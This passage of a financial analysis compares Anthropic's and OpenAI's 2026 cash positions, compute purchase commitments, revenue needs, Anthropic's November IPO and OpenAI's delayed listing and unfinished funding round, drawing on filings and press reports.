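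The calculation also assumes that losses stay the same from year to year, which was badly wrong for OpenAI. At the rate it now expects to use cash in 2026, $25 billion would have run out in the third quarter of that year. The two balances also may not be fully comparable, since Anthropic's includes short-term investments and OpenAI's may not.

### Private money raised in 2026

Investors committed $122 billion to OpenAI in a funding round that closed in March 2026. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February, according to GIC (2026), the Singaporean state fund that co-led the round, and $65 billion in May, in its best-known round of the year. Anthropic's two rounds total $95 billion, so the gap between the companies is smaller than the gap between their largest rounds.

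GIC noted that the $65 billion included $15 billion that large cloud companies had promised earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon. These companies also sell Anthropic computing capacity, so some of their money will return to them as payment for servers.

Parekh reports that Anthropic's accounts show $110.8 billion from all financing in the first half of 2026, about $16 billion more than the two rounds raised. Convertible notes and loans could account for the difference. Adding the $110.8 billion and the half-year's free cash flow to the $20.28 billion Anthropic had at the start of the year gives about $134.5 billion, which is within $3 billion of the $131.7 billion it reported at the end of June.

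### Anthropic's cash flow

Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, compared with an outflow of $1.5 billion a year earlier. The company spent $482 million on equipment, which left free cash flow of about $3.45 billion, by Tully's calculation.

The operating loss for the same six months was $693 million, so cash flow was about $4.6 billion better than the loss. Share-based pay explains part of the difference, as does the $1.1 billion of interest Anthropic earned, which American accounting rules count in operating cash flow but not in the operating loss. More than a quarter of the $3.9 billion in operating cash flow therefore came from interest on investors' money rather than from customers.

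Sacra puts Anthropic's operating cash flow for the first nine months of 2026 at $6.6 billion, which means that about $2.7 billion came in during the third quarter. But cash and short-term investments rose only from $131.7 billion to $131.9 billion in that quarter, so Anthropic must have spent most of the inflow on equipment or other investments. Tully says Anthropic used to rent data centers with the chips already installed but has begun to buy some chips and equip some buildings itself, which would explain the spending. If it does more of this, its free cash flow will fall well below its operating cash flow.

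At the end of September, Anthropic could also borrow $14.8 billion under existing credit agreements. Its November IPO raised more than $100 billion.

### OpenAI's expected $45 billion of cash use

OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80% more than the $25 billion forecast in February, according to people familiar with the company's finances cited in The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It burned $3.7 billion in the first quarter, so it would have to burn an average of $13.8 billion a quarter for the rest of the year to reach $45 billion.

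The reported losses make this plausible. OpenAI's adjusted operating losses for the second and third quarters came to $21 billion, and its adjusted costs rose by $4.1 billion from one to the next. If costs rose by that much every quarter, the adjusted loss for the year would be about $40 billion. Equipment purchases and advance payments to suppliers could account for the other $5 billion, because they use cash before they appear as costs. According to 杨, the main causes are compute contracts and hardware development, including a custom AI chip called Jalapeno and a consumer device.

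OpenAI's reported cash balance of over $100 billion is also consistent with it having used about $30 billion by September. It began the year with about $25 billion and investors committed $122 billion, for a total of about $147 billion. Using $30 billion would have left up to $117 billion, depending on how much of the new money had arrived.

OpenAI expects to use another $40 billion in cash in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says 'enterprise run rate doubled'* (Dina, 2026). This forecast depends on revenue tripling from $35 billion to $105 billion, and implies spending of about $145 billion. If revenue only doubled, to $70 billion, and spending still came to about $145 billion, OpenAI would use $75 billion. It will probably start 2027 with around $85 billion, so it would finish the year with about $10 billion.

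OpenAI could cut its spending, raise more money or borrow. Dina adds that borrowing is expensive for OpenAI because it has no credit rating from the major agencies and has not finished raising its latest private round.

### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

In Anthropic's draft S-1, Reuters found at least $518 billion of planned spending with six partners. The table uses the terms given in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026).

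| Partner | US$ billion | Period | How Anthropic could get out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (cloud) | at least 111.1 | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays any shortfall |
| Amazon (cloud) | 110 | May 2026 to April 2036 | It pays any shortfall |
| Microsoft (cloud) | 31.4 | November 2026 to May 2033 | Only after a serious breach by Microsoft |
| Broadcom (equipment leases) | about 161.2 | not given | Only after a default |
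| xAI (cloud) | up to 84.5 | through 2029 | Mostly with 90 days' notice |
| AMD (computing capacity) | more than 20 | not given | not given |

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom account for $413.7 billion, or 80% of the total. Reuters described an equal share as either impossible to cancel or payable regardless of how much Anthropic uses.

Anthropic's contract with Google commits it to paying at least $111.1 billion for services over the contract, even if it uses less. Its Amazon contract has a similar clause.

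Anthropic raised the Google minimum to $121.3 billion and the Microsoft minimum to $44.9 billion by November. Sean (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that the three cloud contracts then averaged about $34 billion a year. Microsoft has to deliver the capacity first, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft fails to deliver.

### Why the totals for Anthropic differ

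Journalists reported at least six totals for Anthropic's commitments between September and November. They disagree mainly because they count different contracts at different dates.

| Total, US$ billion | Document | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | Draft S-1 | Six partners, including contracts that Anthropic can cancel |
| 441 | October S-1 | Only the non-cancellable 70% of seven contracts worth 630 |
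| up to 750 | October S-1 | Cloud purchases of at least 475, plus chip leases |
| about 800 | October S-1 | Parekh's sum of the commitments to each partner |
| 895.4 | 2 November amendment | All purchase commitments and leases, including some signed after September |
| 900.9 | 10 November amendment | The same, updated |

The $441 billion figure comes from Tully, and the $750 billion figure from Kahn. Tully left out about $189 billion of the $630 billion because Anthropic could cancel that part. This omission accounts for part of the difference between $441 billion and $800 billion, so the difference does not mean that Anthropic almost doubled its obligations.

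The remaining $170 billion probably includes an agreement, described by Sean, for more Google-designed chips from 2028 to 2031. Anthropic left this agreement, which has an estimated cost of $125 billion to $150 billion, out of its table of obligations. Adding that cost to $630 billion gives $755 billion to $780 billion, close to the totals that Kahn and Parekh reported.

The November amendments give the most complete totals, but these include conditional commitments. Of the $895.4 billion, $213.8 billion is subject to conditions or termination rights, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). Anthropic could not easily get out of the remaining commitments, which total about $682 billion.

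The timing of Anthropic's compute payments matters more than their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. The other $449 billion runs from 2031 to 2045, an average of $30 billion a year. Anthropic's heaviest obligations therefore fall in the next four years, although it will probably sign more contracts before they end.

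### What OpenAI has agreed to buy

OpenAI has not published its contracts, so reports of its commitments are less precise. In February 2026 it told investors that it aimed to spend around $600 billion on compute by 2030. 杨 reports a later estimate that its compute agreements through 2030 will cost about $750 billion in total, and Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) describes the same amount as commitments.

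The spending target and the cost of the contracts can both be correct, because OpenAI may have signed new agreements after February or may expect to delay or drop some of the capacity it has agreed to buy. Without the contracts, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference each explains.

An even higher figure, $856 billion, comes from a presentation that OpenAI prepared in July for a computing deal. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that this figure covers "computing power and infrastructure" and so may include things that the February target left out. The $750 billion figure is the most comparable to Anthropic's commitments.

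OpenAI's compute forecast rose while its forecast of cash use fell. In May it expected to use about $305 billion in cash between 2026 and 2030, and in July $278 billion. Stan attributes this to partners who pay for much of the construction. If a partner borrows $10 billion to build a data center and rents it to OpenAI for ten years, OpenAI avoids the initial cost, and many of its rent payments come due after 2030. OpenAI still owes those payments, but a forecast that stops in 2030 leaves them out.

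### How much revenue the commitments require

A rough formula gives the revenue that each company needs to pay for its compute:

revenue needed = (*C* − *M*) ÷ (1 − *o*)

*C* is the compute bill for the period, *M* is the money the company already has, and *o* is what it spends per dollar of revenue on everything except compute and stock-based pay.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and kept 15 cents as adjusted operating profit. It spent the other 27 cents on everything else, so *o* is 0.27. Its compute bill through 2030 is $451.6 billion, and it had $131.9 billion in September. It therefore needs (451.6 − 131.9) ÷ 0.73, or about $438 billion, in revenue over four and a quarter years.

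OpenAI has to pay $750 billion over the five years from 2026 to 2030. It had or raised $147 billion in early 2026, which leaves $603 billion to cover from revenue. If 27 cents of each dollar of revenue again goes to other costs, OpenAI needs about $826 billion of revenue over the five years. It expects to earn $35 billion of that in 2026.

| US$ billion, except growth | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
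| Period in which it must earn the revenue | October 2026 to December 2030 | 2027 to 2030 |
| Average yearly revenue needed | 103 | 198 |
| Latest quarter's revenue times four | 68 | 50 (forecast) |
| Yearly growth needed from that pace | about 16% | about 64% |

Anthropic could therefore absorb a severe slowdown. Its revenue grew 47% in the third quarter, and the scenario requires 16% in a year. If revenue grew 30% a year, it would cover all but about $7 billion of the bill without drawing on the company's savings. With the money from its IPO, Anthropic would need almost no growth.

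With the same 30% growth, OpenAI would spend all of its $147 billion and still be about $284 billion short. OpenAI forecasts much higher revenue, of $105 billion in 2027 and $350 billion in 2030. If revenue grew steadily between those years, it would average about $212 billion a year, slightly more than OpenAI needs. But its run rate did not grow in October or November 2026, so it has started this period well below the required pace.

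The scenario favors OpenAI by assuming low costs other than compute. Sales, marketing and administration alone took 56 cents of each dollar of its revenue in 2025, about twice what the formula allows for all non-compute costs. The result is worse under OpenAI's July forecast, in which it uses $278 billion of cash by 2030. That is $131 billion more than the $147 billion it started with, so OpenAI will have to raise or borrow the difference even if its plan succeeds.

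Anthropic's result depends on its other costs staying at 27 cents per dollar of revenue. They could exceed that if revenue stopped growing while salaries and other fixed costs kept rising. Anthropic would also have to spend more than $451.6 billion if it needed compute beyond its existing contracts or bought much more equipment of its own.

### Scarce capacity and customers who can leave

The best argument for signing such large contracts is that a company without enough servers has to turn customers away. Anthropic wrote in its draft filing, as quoted by Almazora, that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute". Its expensive short-term rentals of computing capacity in the third quarter support this.

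Suppliers also need time and money to build. Dina reports that Broadcom sought $60 billion of debt to pay for chips. Lenders are more willing to finance equipment when a customer has already promised to pay for it. If Anthropic had waited until it was sure of demand, competitors might have taken the capacity.

At a conference in December 2025, Amodei said that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. According to EconoTimes, he said the company plans around a low-growth case near the 10th percentile, a level it expects actual growth to exceed nine times out of ten. The 16% growth in the scenario above is consistent with such caution, but Anthropic has signed many of its contracts since he spoke.

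However, customers have promised Anthropic far less than it has promised its suppliers. Sacra reports that customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future services at the end of September 2026. That is less than a fifth of the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the following 12 months, and some of those services will be delivered after that period. Most of the remaining money has to come from customers who pay by use and can cut back with little notice. Kahn adds that Anthropic's margins would shrink if competition forced it to lower its prices, because its compute bill would not fall with them.

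Long contracts are also a disadvantage if capacity stops being scarce. In early December, The Information ran a headline about unsold Nvidia servers and falling rental rates. If rates keep falling, a rival that waited could get the same capacity for less, while Anthropic would still be paying the prices it agreed to.

Anthropic has some protection because it can leave most of the xAI agreement with 90 days' notice. It could also use spare servers to train new models, although that would not bring in cash immediately. Its largest suppliers might agree to easier terms in a crisis, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft own shares in Anthropic and would lose money if it failed. But they also sell competing AI services, and Anthropic warned that their incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

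So far, Anthropic has had too little capacity to meet demand, and the contracts look worthwhile. OpenAI is at more immediate risk of paying for unused servers, as its sales have already fallen short of its plans. If its revenue stayed at $50 billion in 2027 and it still spent $145 billion, it would run out of cash before the end of the year. How quickly it could reduce that spending depends on cancellation terms that it has not made public.

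## What the results meant for the two stock market listings

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a value of about $1.5 trillion, although it had been much smaller than OpenAI in 2025. OpenAI was still private in early December. It expected to list in the first half of 2027 and had secured about $11 billion in a private funding round that it hoped would raise up to $20 billion. Investors appear to have given little weight to 2025 revenue when valuing either company.

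### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November and began trading on Nasdaq the next day. The base offering raised $81.3 billion, the most of any IPO, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Some press reports gave larger totals because Anthropic sold more shares than the base offering included. Anthropic (2026) published the final numbers on 20 November.

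| Shares sold at $83 | Million shares | US$ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Base offering | 980 | 81.3 |
| Underwriters' option | 147 | 12.2 |
| Whole IPO | 1,127 | 93.5 |
| Private sale to seven companies | 313 | 26.0 |
| Total | 1,440 | 119.5 |

*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) gives a total of $107 billion for the base offering plus the private sale. Anthropic itself received $117.6 billion before fees, excluding the roughly $2 billion of shares sold by existing shareholders. With the $131.9 billion it held at the end of September, that makes about $250 billion.

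The seven companies in the private sale were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC. All make chips or rent out cloud servers, and several have large contracts with Anthropic. They paid the same price as the public, but they also profit from Anthropic's spending, so their $26 billion is weaker evidence of the shares' value than the money from unconnected investors.

Pejic calls the $1.5 trillion valuation a disappointment because investors had expected $2 trillion. But the price was above the range Anthropic had offered. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), an automated news summary, cites an AOL report that the company had planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, for a valuation of up to $1.4 trillion. If that is right, Anthropic raised both the price and the number of shares while marketing them, which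 companies do only when demand is strong. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) also reports strong demand, with up to 20% of the shares set aside for individual investors.

### Anthropic's share price up to early December

The values in the last column assume about 18.1 billion shares, the number implied by $1.5 trillion at $83 each.

| 2026 | Share price, US$ | Compared with $83 | Company value, US$ trillion |
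|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, opening | 111.50 | +34% | 2.0 |
| 19 November, close | just over 97 | +17% | 1.8 |
| 20 November | 88.65 | +7% | 1.6 |
| Low in the following week | 73.85 | −11% | 1.3 |
| 30 November, close | 106.45 | +28% | 1.9 |
| 3 December, close | 119.68 | +44% | 2.2 |
| 4 December, 9:47 am | 114.44 | +38% | 2.1 |

The first-day close is from Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026), the second-day price from webindia123's *Anthropic shares fall nearly 9% to USD 88.65* (2026), and the 3 December close from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026). The shares reached a record $124.17 on 4 December before falling back within minutes, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*.

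Anthropic's financial results can't explain these swings, because its third-quarter figures had been public since 2 November. Pejic attributes the recovery to the company's inclusion in a major share index and to news that its models might have broken some encryption standards. A small supply of shares probably made the price more volatile. The IPO covered only about 6% of the company, and about a tenth of those shares were traded on 3 December.

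The banks also had less reason than usual to support the price. In a typical IPO, they sell about 15% more shares than the base offering. They buy the extra shares from the company at the IPO price if the price rises, or in the market if it falls, which slows the fall. Anthropic's banks had bought all the extra shares from the company by 20 November, so they did not need to buy any in the market when the price dropped below $83 a few days later.

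### OpenAI's plans for a listing

OpenAI announced its confidential S-1 on 8 June 2026. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company had not decided when to list.

Friar, the finance chief, told staff in August that OpenAI "will be a public company in 2027", or sooner if the business kept growing fast, according to a CNBC report relayed in *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (Dina, 2026). She called the IPO "another fundraise" and said the $122 billion raised in March gave the company flexibility. She also told staff not to worry if Anthropic listed first.

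On 1 December the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI now expected to list in the first half of 2027. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) treats this as a delay from an earlier plan to list in 2026. The change was smaller than the headline implies, because three months before Anthropic's IPO Friar had already named 2027 as the latest date. Between August and December, OpenAI gave up only the chance of listing sooner.

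OpenAI has publicly announced only the June filing. CNBC relied on two people familiar with Friar's remarks, and the *Financial Times* on unnamed sources. OpenAI could change its plans again without contradicting its public statements.

The listing date also affects which accounts investors will see. Under SEC rules, a loss-making company that goes public after mid-February generally has to include audited accounts for the year just ended. If OpenAI lists later than that, its headline figures will be for 2026, and its 2025 results will appear only for comparison.

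### OpenAI's unfinished funding round

OpenAI has been trying to raise more private money since September, and it has lowered its terms twice.

| Date of report, 2026 | Amount sought, US$ billion | Valuation, US$ trillion |
|---|---|---|
| September (original terms) | 30 | at least 1.4 |
| 25 October | up to 30 | 1.25 |
| 30 October | about 20 | 1.25 |
| 1 December | up to 20, of which about 11 secured | 1.25 |

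OpenAI's valuation fell first, to $1.25 trillion. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead*, reports that sources described the funding round as an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO, with up to $30 billion coming from investors in the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue. Five days later, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was seeking about $20 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

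*OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) gives the fullest account of the newspaper's December report. Investors had committed about $11 billion in a first stage, and OpenAI gave others more time to join. One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors. One adviser's clients are a small sample, and most of the expected participants are large funds. But the newspaper also cited six people familiar with the fundraising, and the lower targets also suggest weak demand.

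Stan reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the news site Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. That may have been true of Anthropic's IPO, but OpenAI was then offering shares it could not sell.

The lower valuation is still well above the $852 billion at which investors valued OpenAI in March. Friar confirmed that the round was still open and at almost one and a half times that figure, which fits the reported $1.25 trillion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI’s Ongoing Raise Carries a Valuation Nearly 50% Above March*, 2026).

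OpenAI does not need the remaining $11 billion immediately, since it reportedly has more than $100 billion in cash. The $11 billion would cover only about 100 days in 2027, when the company expects to use $40 billion. The round therefore matters more as a test of the price investors will accept before the IPO.

### What investors paid for each dollar of revenue

A price-to-revenue multiple is a company's value divided by its yearly revenue. If a company is worth $1 billion and has $50 million in yearly revenue, its multiple is 20. Investors often use this measure for companies without profits. For a fast-growing company, the multiple depends heavily on which period's revenue they use.

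| Value divided by revenue | Anthropic at its IPO ($1.5 trillion) | Anthropic on 3 December ($2.16 trillion) | OpenAI's target ($1.25 trillion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 revenue, as reported | 327 | 471 | 96 |
| 2025 revenue, Anthropic net | 354 | 510 | 96 |
| Third quarter of 2026 times four, as reported | 22 | 32 | 31 |
| Third quarter times four, Anthropic net | 24 | 35 | 31 |
| Third quarter times four, OpenAI gross (estimate) | 22 | 32 | 22 |

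Relative to 2025 revenue, Anthropic's IPO valuation was more than three times as high as OpenAI's target valuation. Relative to revenue in the third quarter of 2026, it was almost 30% lower, because Anthropic's quarterly revenue had grown to almost 15 times its 2025 average, while OpenAI's had grown to only three times its average.

If investors had valued Anthropic at 96 times its 2025 revenue, the same multiple as OpenAI, it would have been worth about $440 billion, less than a third of its value at the IPO.

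Anthropic's earlier funding rounds are further evidence that investors followed current sales.

| Anthropic in 2026 | Value, US$ billion | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Multiple of current revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 380 | 83 | 20 |
| May | 965 | 210 | 21 |
| November | 1,500 | 327 | 22 |

Current revenue is four times the revenue of the quarter in which the round took place. For the November round, it is four times third-quarter revenue, because fourth-quarter revenue is unknown. Anthropic's valuation as a multiple of 2025 revenue quadrupled in nine months, while its multiple of current revenue hardly changed. Investors in February and May did not yet know the full quarter's revenue, but they could estimate it from recent sales.

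OpenAI was worth more than twice as much as Anthropic in February and March. Anthropic overtook OpenAI in valuation in May, in the same quarter that it overtook OpenAI in revenue.

The 2025 accounts still mattered to investors because they were the latest audited figures and the base for measuring growth in 2026. But the business had since changed too much for its 2025 revenue to be a useful guide to its value.

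Counting Anthropic's partner sales net of the partners' cut makes little difference. If that cut was the same as in 2025, Anthropic's IPO multiple rises from 22 to 24, still below OpenAI's 31.

Counting OpenAI's partner sales gross matters much more. It raises the company's run rate by 40%, from $50 billion to $70 billion. Raising third-quarter revenue by the same percentage would lower OpenAI's multiple to 22, the same as Anthropic's at the IPO.

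The gross figure makes OpenAI look cheaper than it is, and the net figure ignores the server costs that its partners bear, so the best multiple for comparing OpenAI with Anthropic is probably between 22 and 31.

Even at the bottom of that range, OpenAI was asking investors to pay as much per dollar of revenue as they had paid for Anthropic. But its operating loss was about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, compared with 3 cents at Anthropic. A buyer would need to expect much faster growth from OpenAI, or a large improvement in its margins, to justify that price.

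### Whether Anthropic made OpenAI's listing harder

*OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that an investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* that "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI". Pejic suggests this may be because Anthropic had more revenue in the third quarter, a similar growth rate and an operating loss about one twenty-fourth the size of OpenAI's. He thinks nobody would choose OpenAI's shares over Anthropic's without a heavy discount.

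He calls the result a "down-round trap". In a down round, a company sells shares for less than earlier investors paid. Those investors lose money on paper, and the company raises less cash per share. It can also lose the confidence of employees and customers who expected its value to keep rising.

At Anthropic's IPO multiple of 22 times third-quarter revenue, OpenAI would be worth about $885 billion, a 29% discount to its current target but slightly above its March valuation. Investors who bought in March would roughly break even, while those who put in the $11 billion at a $1.25 trillion valuation would lose more than a quarter of their money. Two investors told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI might have to list below $1.25 trillion unless attitudes to AI improved.

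The timing weakens part of this argument. OpenAI had lowered its target valuation by 25 October, a day before Anthropic's S-1 became public and more than three weeks before Anthropic set its IPO price. The IPO therefore cannot have caused the cut, though it may have made the round harder to complete.

A better explanation for the cut is the correction of OpenAI's run rate in early October. A valuation of $1.4 trillion is 20 times a run rate of $70 billion, but 28 times a run rate of $50 billion. An investor who had used the higher run rate would have had good reason to ask for a lower price, even though OpenAI had not lost any sales. Landymore writes that investors had not forgotten the correction, but none of those quoted gave it as the reason for the cut, so the connection is an inference.

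Pejic also argues that Anthropic's modest debut set a cautious standard for other AI companies. At the close on 3 December, the day before his article appeared, Anthropic was worth about $2.16 trillion, more than the $2 trillion that investors had first expected. At Anthropic's multiple that day, OpenAI would be worth about $1.28 trillion, slightly more than it was asking. Anthropic's share price was therefore an obstacle for OpenAI in late November but not in early December, at least for investors willing to overlook the difference in losses.

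The difference in results is a more lasting problem for OpenAI than its limited disclosure. Before October, investors could compare OpenAI only with leaked or selected figures from Anthropic. They now have hundreds of details from a public filing for which Anthropic is legally liable, and Landymore reports that investors are frustrated by how little OpenAI discloses. OpenAI can fix this by publishing its own S-1, but investors will then be able to compare the two companies' losses line by line.

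Pejic adds that Anthropic receives 55% of what businesses spend on direct access to AI models through software, nearly double OpenAI's share. This estimate deserves some caution because it comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. It also leaves out much of Google's business, which sells AI as part of larger packages.

### The case for OpenAI's own prospectus

Some investors expected OpenAI's filing to look better than Anthropic's in certain respects. In late October, *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) identified two possible advantages for OpenAI: growth that was speeding up while Anthropic's slowed, and a large consumer business.

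The growth argument was reasonable at the time, and the third-quarter results fit it. OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that its run rate rose more than 70% that quarter.

The argument is now much weaker, because OpenAI's run rate stopped rising after September. A prospectus published in the first half of 2027 would probably show the slowdown. Growth could still resume after two flat months, but it would have to before OpenAI could present itself as the faster-growing company.

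The consumer argument has held up better. Aman Verjee of Practical Venture Capital told Forlini that OpenAI had a "strong consumer brand and presence", and Jonathan Tower of the venture firm Catapult thought this could lead to higher margins. By December, OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, of whom nearly 100 million paid. If these counts use the same definitions as those reported in mid-2026, the share who pay has risen from roughly 6% to 8%.

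OpenAI can also earn money from free users by showing them ads. Forlini reports that 100,000 advertisers had signed up to advertise in ChatGPT by October. Advertising revenue would help cover the cost of serving free users, and Anthropic has no consumer audience of similar size to show ads to.

However, OpenAI's recent growth came mainly from businesses. Its run rate from business customers doubled in the third quarter while its total run rate rose by about 70%, so consumer sales must have grown by less than 70%. The consumer business makes OpenAI less dependent on the market that Anthropic leads, but there is no public evidence yet that it is more profitable.

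Tower was sceptical about both companies and warned that investors were confusing the size of the AI opportunity with the profits AI companies would make from it. Price cuts at both companies give his view some support, since customers gain from them whether or not the sellers do.

### Market conditions and the choice to stay private

OpenAI's timing may also have had little to do with Anthropic. Share prices fell in the autumn, and interest rates rose. On 4 December the Nasdaq dropped 2.37%. Choe (2026) reports in *Sharp drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks* that losses in AI shares wiped out the market's gains for the week. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) puts the yield on ten-year US government bonds at 5.02%. Investors saw a roughly 95% chance that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates at its meeting on 8 and 9 December.

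Higher interest rates reduce a company's value more when its profits are further in the future. At an interest rate of 5%, a profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $61 today. At 6%, it is worth about $56, or 9% less. A profit due in two years loses only 2% of its value. Anthropic is already close to breaking even, while OpenAI expects to use tens of billions of dollars in 2027, so the same rise in rates should reduce OpenAI's value by more.

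But Anthropic still managed to list in a bad market. Stan reports that US share indexes fell to seven-month lows on the day of its debut. Market conditions can explain why OpenAI might get a lower price, but not why Anthropic could sell a record amount of shares while OpenAI struggled to raise $20 billion.

OpenAI's results also contributed to the bad conditions. An analyst quoted in The Brussels Times' *Wall Street ends in the red as tech stocks stumble* (2026) linked the fall on 4 December to reports that OpenAI had missed its revenue target. OpenAI was only one of the causes, because Nvidia's shares had other problems that day, including a report that the company would miss a filing deadline. Still, OpenAI's sales can move the whole market, so market conditions are not a separate explanation for its difficulties.

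The other possibility is that OpenAI preferred to wait. Dina reports that the company had signalled before August that it might hold off until 2027 to get a higher price. A private company also doesn't have to publish its quarterly results, which is useful when they are poor. Friar's remarks in August fit this explanation well, because OpenAI had raised $122 billion only five months earlier and had no urgent need for more.

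By December that explanation was less convincing on its own. OpenAI had gone back to investors for more money, accepted a lower valuation and still not filled the round. The public record cannot show whether it would have listed in 2026 if the terms had been better.
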